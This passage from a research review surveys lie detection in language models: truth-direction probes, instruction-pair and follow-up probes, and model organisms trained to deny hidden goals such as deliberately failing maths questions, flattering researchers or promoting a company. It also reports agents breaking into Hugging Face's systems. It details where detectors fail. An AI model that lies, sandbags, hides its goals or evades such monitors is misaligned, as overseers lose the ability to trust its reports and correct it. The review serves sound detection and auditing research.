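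Marks and Tegmark suggest that this happened because truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 in the translation statements. Making a false translation seem more plausible may be enough to change its label. A better test would intervene on negated translations, where the correlation is −0.89 and truth and probability predict different results. The current experiment shows that these directions influence the model's verdicts, but not whether they represent truth or probability. Marks and Tegmark also accept that their uncontroversial statements cannot distinguish truth from common belief.

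A model could still plausibly encode truth because doing so helps it predict text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer toy model on text in which true statements tended to appear together, as did false ones. The model first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false along a line, which improved its predictions. A direction learned this way might represent the kind of text the model is reading as much as the model's own view.

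### Why negation misleads a probe

Marks and Tegmark found that training on both city statements and their negations improved transfer to other negated statements. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation for this and for the failures that Levinstein and Herrmann had reported. They propose that activations contain two truth directions. The general direction, t_G, points from false to true in all statements. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones. They approximate a statement's activations as

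a = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones.

Suppose that t_G = (1, 0), t_P = (0, 2) and μ = 0. True affirmative statements are then at (1, 2) and false ones at (−1, −2), so a difference-in-means probe trained only on affirmative statements has the direction (1, 2).

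| Statement | Activations | Score along (1, 2) | Score along t_G |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rome is in Italy" (true) | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| "Rome is in Spain" (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| "Rome is not in Spain" (true) | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| "Rome is not in Italy" (false) | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The probe classifies both affirmative statements correctly but gets both negations wrong. When t_G and t_P are at right angles, as here, a true negation scores |t_G|² − |t_P|², so the probe misclassifies negations whenever t_P is longer than t_G. A probe trained on both kinds of statement can recover t_G, which classifies all four statements correctly.

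In LLaMA3-8B, an estimate of t_G separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. Bürger and colleagues found a similar pair of directions in several other models. Their classifier combines the score along t_G with a measure of whether the statement is negated, because negated and affirmative statements need slightly different thresholds. It also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or" and on German translations, neither of which was in its training data.

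Bürger and colleagues then applied their classifier to lies the model told in role-play. In one scenario, an estate agent who badly needs a sale knows about a hidden termite problem; in the honest version, the house has no termites. The classifier labelled 94% of the replies correctly, compared with 79% for logistic regression. This is encouraging for a classifier trained only on simple factual statements, but the test was small. One author sorted 208 replies by hand and kept only the 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies. The prompts also included the incentive to lie, so the classifier may have responded partly to the scenario. The researchers did not test interventions along their two directions.

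Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the two-direction structure depends on the layer. They trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of the model Bürger and colleagues had studied at layer 12. Between layers 4 and 10, probes trained on affirmative city statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, as in the toy example. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G for 9%. The shares were about equal at layer 12, and t_G had the larger share in the middle layers. The two-dimensional structure may therefore be a stage in the model's processing, and an auditor could avoid some failures by choosing a later layer.

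### How general truth directions are

Negation changes only the form of a statement. A lie detector would also have to work across subjects, tasks and motives for lying, and the evidence that a truth direction generalizes across these is weaker.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct in seven datasets. Probes transferred between sets of general knowledge questions, but mostly failed to transfer between these and mathematics or biology. Training on six datasets did not produce a good probe for the seventh. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) similarly reported values no higher than 0.31 between directions for three question sets in five small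 models. The probes in both studies, like those of Cheang and colleagues, predict whether an answer is correct, not whether the model believes it, so their poor transfer is weaker evidence against a lie detector.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that models have both general and specific truth directions. They tested Llama-3.3-70B on five types of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgements. Probes trained on any one type transferred well to the others. The probes also transferred to some existing tests of deception, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on two new kinds of lie.

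The first was sycophantic lying, in which the model gives up its own answer to agree with the user. Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again after a user who claimed expertise had proposed an answer. They paired cases where the model switched to the user's answer with cases where it kept its own.

The second kind, expectation-inverted lying, is more debatable. The prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, which led the user to expect false statements, so the researchers counted true ones as lies. True statements are not lies if the model believes them. But a probe that tracked literal truth would have an AUROC near 0 on these examples, so a result near 0.55 suggests that the instruction also disturbed the truth signal.

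A single probe trained on all these domains performed well on all of them. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that a general direction exists and that training on one domain fails to find it. The result is compatible with that of Azizian and colleagues, because the probe was tested only on domains included in its training. It shows that one direction can detect the kinds of lie used in training, but not that it would detect a new kind. The direction also cannot represent literal truth alone, because it has to classify true statements as honest in one context and as lies in another.

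Ying and colleagues also question whether low cosine similarity shows that directions are unrelated. Activations in their data vary mainly along fewer than 100 directions out of 8,192, so two probes can have very different weights in the remaining directions and still give similar scores. They propose a weighted measure,

similarity(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

where a and b are the weights of two probes and Σ records how activations vary and covary in the test data. This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer performance, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The formula is equivalent to the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. A probe that agrees with an accurate one will naturally do well, so the close fit is partly built in, and an auditor cannot calculate it for a kind of lie without examples.

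The general direction also did badly when Ying and colleagues used it to intervene on Llama-3.1-8B with factual questions. They measured how much each intervention changed the log probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one. Domain-specific directions raised the difference by an average of 0.05, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, and the general direction may have done worse because it mixes factual truth with sycophancy. Still, a direction can transfer widely as a classifier even if the model doesn't use it to answer truthfully.

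Training a model to be an assistant may make transfer harder. Ying and colleagues compared chat models with their base versions, which had only the initial training on text. Probes trained on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both the 70B and 8B Llama models. In the chat versions, the AUROCs were 0.62 and 0.59, respectively.

Probes also do worse on more difficult statements. Poulis and colleagues used statements of the form "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. Probes trained and tested on lists of two cities were almost perfect, but performance dropped with three cities, and the AUROC was about 0.75 with five. Probes for arithmetic also got worse as the number of operations grew. The researchers left the comparison with the models' own performance to future work, so the probes may have done worse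 because the models had no beliefs about whether the harder statements were true.

The wording around a statement can change the direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the directions they found had low cosine similarity to those from the bare statements. Probes trained without the question often did worse when it was present. But with the question included, probes trained on arithmetic transferred almost perfectly to simple factual statements, which they had not done without it.

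A similar remedy helps with conversations. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, tested two models with about 8 billion parameters on prewritten dialogues. Probes trained on single statements transferred well to short dialogues that ended in a falsehood, but poorly when more conversation followed the falsehood. Ending every dialogue with a fixed phrase that asked the model to consider truth and lies greatly improved transfer from short dialogues to longer ones. An unrelated request to count letters also helped, but less, so part of the benefit came from giving every text the same ending. The probes still depended on subtracting the average activations for each topic and format, which an auditor could not compute from a single conversation.

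## Tests on models that lie

Confirming that a model lied is itself a form of lie detection, so the result of any test on lies depends on how the researchers labelled their examples.

### Finding known lies

The usual way to make a model lie is to give it a role and a motive, but the model may treat the situation as fiction. In one MASK prompt, the model plays a secret service agent who is hiding a security incident when the President asks whether some classified documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, but it also described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. MASK counts the answer as a lie, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to mislead anyone. When they asked it who had most likely written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, which it seldom did for prompts from real applications.

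A false answer can also be a clumsy attempt to follow instructions. Smith and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B a multiple-choice question about viruses from a user who demanded a single-letter answer and claimed that the correct one would let them build a bioweapon. The model frequently gave a wrong letter and then told the user that it was trying to disrupt their plan. This seems to be a compromise between refusing and obeying, since the explanation would have defeated any attempt to fool the user.

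Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can clearly label an answer as deceptive when the reasoning includes a statement like "I should hide this." But if they rely on this evidence alone, they will label as honest every lie that the model doesn't mention in its reasoning. A probe that only detected talk of deception would then get a perfect score. Smith and colleagues think that current models need written reasoning for complex deception, but they concede that researchers might not notice deception that happens without it.

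Fine-tuning doesn't remove the difficulty, because the model may learn only a reflexive response. Training a model on invented documents that treat a claim as fact doesn't always make the model believe it, especially when the claim is implausible. Smith and colleagues see more promise in beliefs that affect other behaviour. For example, a model that believes the user is a woman may tailor its advice accordingly while denying that it knows the user's gender.

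Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms with publicly available weights and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Many were built on Llama 3.3 70B, whose reports about itself are unreliable even before it is trained as a model organism. When asked about four hidden behaviours it did not have, the original Llama model said it had them in 17.5% to 20% of answers, compared with 0% to 2.5% for two newer Qwen models.

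### The instruction-pair probe

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained the probe that most later studies use for comparison in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes its training pairs. The two halves of each pair have the same reply from the model, a simple fact, but different instructions. One instruction is "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other replaces "an honest" with "a deceptive". The training text leaves out the last five tokens of each reply, so it might stop at "The blue whale is the", before the statement becomes true or false. A logistic regression then learned to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received.

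The probe therefore learns a signal associated with being instructed to deceive, like the honesty vector of Zou and colleagues. Researchers hope the same signal appears when a model deceives without being told to. In the first tests, the probe reportedly caught at least 96% of lies at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and its AUROC was above 0.96 on scenarios such as concealing insider trading.

Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the first figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The probe scores each token and averages the scores over an answer. The threshold should be a value that only 1% of these averages exceed across many ordinary answers. The code instead chose a value that 1% of the individual token scores exceeded, which gives long answers more weight. After Cooney and colleagues corrected this, the share of lies caught on a set of role-play scenarios fell from 96%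 to 73.2%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that the threshold was unstable and that a different choice of layer could change the share of lies caught considerably.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 10 are lies. At the corrected rate, the probe catches about 7 of the lies and also flags about 10 of the 990 honest answers, so only 42% of its alarms are correct. At the original rate of 96%, 49% would have been correct. The correction therefore mainly affects the number of missed lies. For 90% of alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1%.

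The wording of the instructions also matters. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B and found that the choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, while the layer and the set of facts each explained less than 3%. The original pair had an average AUROC of 0.689 across ten test sets, but only 0.374 on MASK questions about known facts, which means that honest answers usually received higher lie scores than lies did. An instruction pair about being dishonest under pressure raised the AUROC on those questions to 0.697.

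The best single pair averaged 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each test set after seeing the results gave 0.797. Probes trained on examples from the test sets reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Detecting a familiar kind of lie is much easier than detecting a new one, as with the truth directions that Ying and colleagues studied.

Two studies from November 2025 were also discouraging. *Liars' Bench*, by Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, covers prompted and trained lying. Cooney and colleagues report that the instruction-pair probe was close to chance in many of the benchmark's settings, although in one setting their own automated check disagreed with the answer key on 34% of the supposed lies by Llama 3.3 70B. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, by Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, compared methods on five kinds of dishonest Claude model without using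 labelled examples of the lies in question. Asking the model whether its own statements were truthful gave an average AUROC of 0.82, and asking a version fine-tuned for honesty gave 0.88. Truth probes did worse than these simpler methods.

### Prompted and trained lying

The probes may have failed because they didn't transfer to lies that models were trained to tell, or because the models weren't actually lying, and it was hard to tell which. Cooney and colleagues therefore tested detectors on many models prompted to lie, and on models trained to lie whose beliefs they had tried to verify.

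Researchers compared the instruction-pair probe with a new probe that uses a follow-up question. After the model answered, they asked it "Did you lie in the last message?" and recorded its activations at the word "yes" or "no". To train this probe, they asked models which country a famous city is in. Some prompts told the model to be honest, some to lie and then confess, and some to lie and then deny it. Honest models and models that deny lying both answer "no", so the probe cannot tell them apart by that word alone.

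Two other detectors do not use activations. One follows the model's answer with 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and classifies the model by the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no". The other gives a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, the conversation and the model's written reasoning but not the system prompt, which would contain any instruction to lie.

To test prompted lying, Cooney and colleagues used trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They paired 64 prompts that encouraged honesty with 64 that encouraged lying through pressure, role-play or direct instruction. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between balanced accuracy and an index of general capability. The trend was loose, and on Kimi K2.6, the highest-ranked model, the instruction-pair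 probe scored 0.84 and the follow-up probe 0.73. Some of the role-play prompts may also have changed what a model believed, so Cooney and colleagues use this test mainly to compare detectors.

Each model organism for trained lying had one of seven hidden behaviours. These were assuming the user was a man, assuming the user was a woman, deliberately failing maths questions asked in English, promoting itself, inventing citations on AI safety, steering users away from harming animals, and flattering Anthropic researchers. Cooney and colleagues wrote a system prompt for each behaviour, collected the model's responses, had another model edit them lightly, and fine-tuned the original model on the edited responses without the prompt. They did this with Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and dropped one of the 14 organisms because it did not lie consistently.

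To verify the beliefs, Cooney and colleagues first kept only responses in which the model's reasoning clearly showed the belief. One organism reasoned that it knew the user was female and should deny it, then told the user it had no information about their gender. But the training data included such reasoning, so the organism might have been repeating it. They therefore tested the gender and maths organisms on new tasks that made the belief relevant without asking about it. For example, translating "I went to the bakery" into French requires a choice between masculine and feminine forms. The gender organisms acted on the intended belief in 60% of these cases for Qwen 3.5 and 78% for Qwen 3.6, and the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions. This is better evidence than most earlier organisms had, but the researchers did not run this second test on the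 other four behaviours.

Every detector that did not read the reasoning performed much worse on these organisms than on prompted lying by the original models. The table gives medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
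| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Researchers set both probes' thresholds to flag 1% of answers to ordinary requests. The two probes ranked the organisms' answers about equally well, so the follow-up probe's higher balanced accuracy probably comes from a threshold that transferred better to the organisms' answers.

Another test suggests that the probes failed for different reasons. Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen 3.5 27B the system prompts for the gender behaviours, so that it told the same lies without fine-tuning. The instruction-pair probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.50, which suggests that it does not transfer to this kind of lie at all. The follow-up probe scored 0.85, so fine-tuning probably caused its lower score on the fine-tuned model.

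The judge had a median balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the organisms. This figure overstates how well it detects lies in general, because the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning it read. It would be less useful against a model that hid its intentions in its reasoning. The organisms may also be easier for probes than a dishonest commercial model would be, because their makers derived them from prompted behaviour, used two closely related base models, and did not train any of them to evade a detector.

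### Training on more kinds of lie

Four months later, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reported much better results on seven of the same model organisms. They suspected that earlier probes had been too simple and trained on too few kinds of lie, so they built a training set of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources.

The transcripts' labels avoid most of the difficulty of determining what a model believes, because each lie contradicts something established earlier in the text. In many of the transcripts, an assistant answers a question truthfully or falsely, and the user then asks whether the answer was accurate. The assistant can reply "yes" or "no" honestly or dishonestly, whether or not its first answer was true. Researchers can therefore use the same transcripts to train probes for any competent model. It was unclear whether such probes would also detect lies that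 the transcript does not reveal, such as a model's denial of a hidden goal.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tried four kinds of probe. The largest, which they call axial, is a small transformer that takes in activations from six layers and all the tokens of the last exchange. They asked each organism whether it had a particular hidden goal, either its own or another organism's. Denying its own goal was a lie, and denying another's was honest. They kept lies whose written reasoning revealed the goal, removed that reasoning, and added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" The score was the difference between the probe's outputs for the replies "Yes" and "No".

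They compared this with a simple baseline that used only the model's own probabilities for the two replies to that question. The table gives the AUROC for each organism, including Bird Labs, which they trained themselves.

| Hidden behaviour | Axial probe | Model's answer probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Promotes a company, Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Protects animals | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 |
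| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Assumes the user is male | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Assumes the user is female | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Fails maths questions in English | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight organisms. But its median was 0.908, compared with 0.913 for the baseline, which used the answer probabilities. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the probe caught a median of 40% of lies and the baseline 39%. The probe beat the baseline on the flattery and citation organisms but did worse on the gender organisms. The result is good evidence that lies of this kind can be detected, but weak evidence that an auditor needs activations to detect them.

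Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the maths organism may not believe it has a hidden goal when asked about it. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, also did worst on this organism. The probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the conversation already included an example of the organism answering a maths question. They conclude that the probe can detect this lie in some settings.

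The explanation is plausible but difficult to test. The organism did state in its reasoning that it was trained to underperform, which is the evidence Cooney and colleagues used to verify belief. If the probe's failure were taken as a sign that the belief was absent, the probe could never miss a lie. The added example also changes the task, because it puts the behaviour that the model denies into the conversation. The denial then contradicts its context, and the probe was trained on contradictions of that kind.

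The Bird Labs organism has a hidden goal that depends on who the user is. If the system prompt says that the user is an enterprise customer, the model recommends renting computer chips from Bird Labs, a fictional company, and denies having this goal. If the user is on the free tier, it behaves like the original model. The probe caught 94% of the false denials to enterprise customers at a 2% false-alarm rate, but flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users. It may have been right in both cases, since the model has no such goal when it talks to free users. But an auditor who asked about the goal only as a free user would get a denial and no alarm, and could wrongly conclude that the model never has it.

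Two further tests used models that were not fine-tuned for the experiment. In the first, a hint led a model to change an answer it had given ten times out of ten without the hint. The axial probe, with its threshold set on separate honest transcripts, caught 53% to 97% of the lies on all but the smallest models, with false-alarm rates of 0% to 7%. This is encouraging because thresholds had often failed to transfer before. In the second, the probes distinguished Chinese models' false answers about politically sensitive topics from their truthful ones, with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. However, a judge model had selected only the clearest examples based on their text, so the probes may have responded partly to what the answers said.

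The headline figures of the two studies can't be compared directly, because Cooney and colleagues emphasise balanced accuracy, which depends on a threshold, while Hollinsworth and colleagues emphasise AUROC. The closest comparison is on the seven organisms the studies share, where the median AUROC was 0.75 for the follow-up probe and 0.94 for the axial probe. Even there, the questions, honest examples and training data differed, and the 0.75 figure includes organisms built on Qwen 3.5. Hollinsworth and colleagues also left the written reasoning in place for this comparison, and in every lie that reasoning revealed the hidden goal.

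They tried to separate the causes by training simple one-layer probes on their own data. These probes had median AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.86 at the four deeper layers. The best one closed a little over half the gap, so the probe's design and the other differences may matter about equally. On the maths organism, the axial probe scored 0.70 and the older follow-up probe about 0.74.

### Misleading truths and access for auditors

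None of these probes is meant to detect deception that involves no false statements. Hollinsworth and colleagues explicitly exclude misleading but true statements. The model organism that protects animals could answer a request for a beef recipe by recommending lentils and say only true things about them. The tests score only its later denial that it was steering the user.

As a partial remedy, Smith and colleagues suggest questioning the model afterwards and applying a lie detector to its replies. Asking the model directly why it recommended lentils could turn an omission into a statement that is either honest or a lie. This works only if the auditor suspects the right thing, and the model may evade the second question too.

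Outside auditors also need access to activations, which companies are reluctant to give because activations might expose trade secrets. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much this access helps detect lies, using examples from Liars' Bench and four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They trained small neural networks to detect lies from the reply text, then added word probabilities to the input, and then activations one layer at a time, starting with the last layer.

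Access to a first layer of activations made a crucial difference, while more examples and larger networks helped modestly. Larger networks also helped with kinds of lie that were missing from the training data, but further access did not always help with these. A company might therefore be able to give auditors much of the benefit by sharing a single layer. However, the networks had at most 30,000 parameters, and a better method might extract more information from the other layers, as the axial probe seems to.

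Auditors often have less access than this. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could not query the main model involved, so they could not have asked it a follow-up question or used a probe on its answer.
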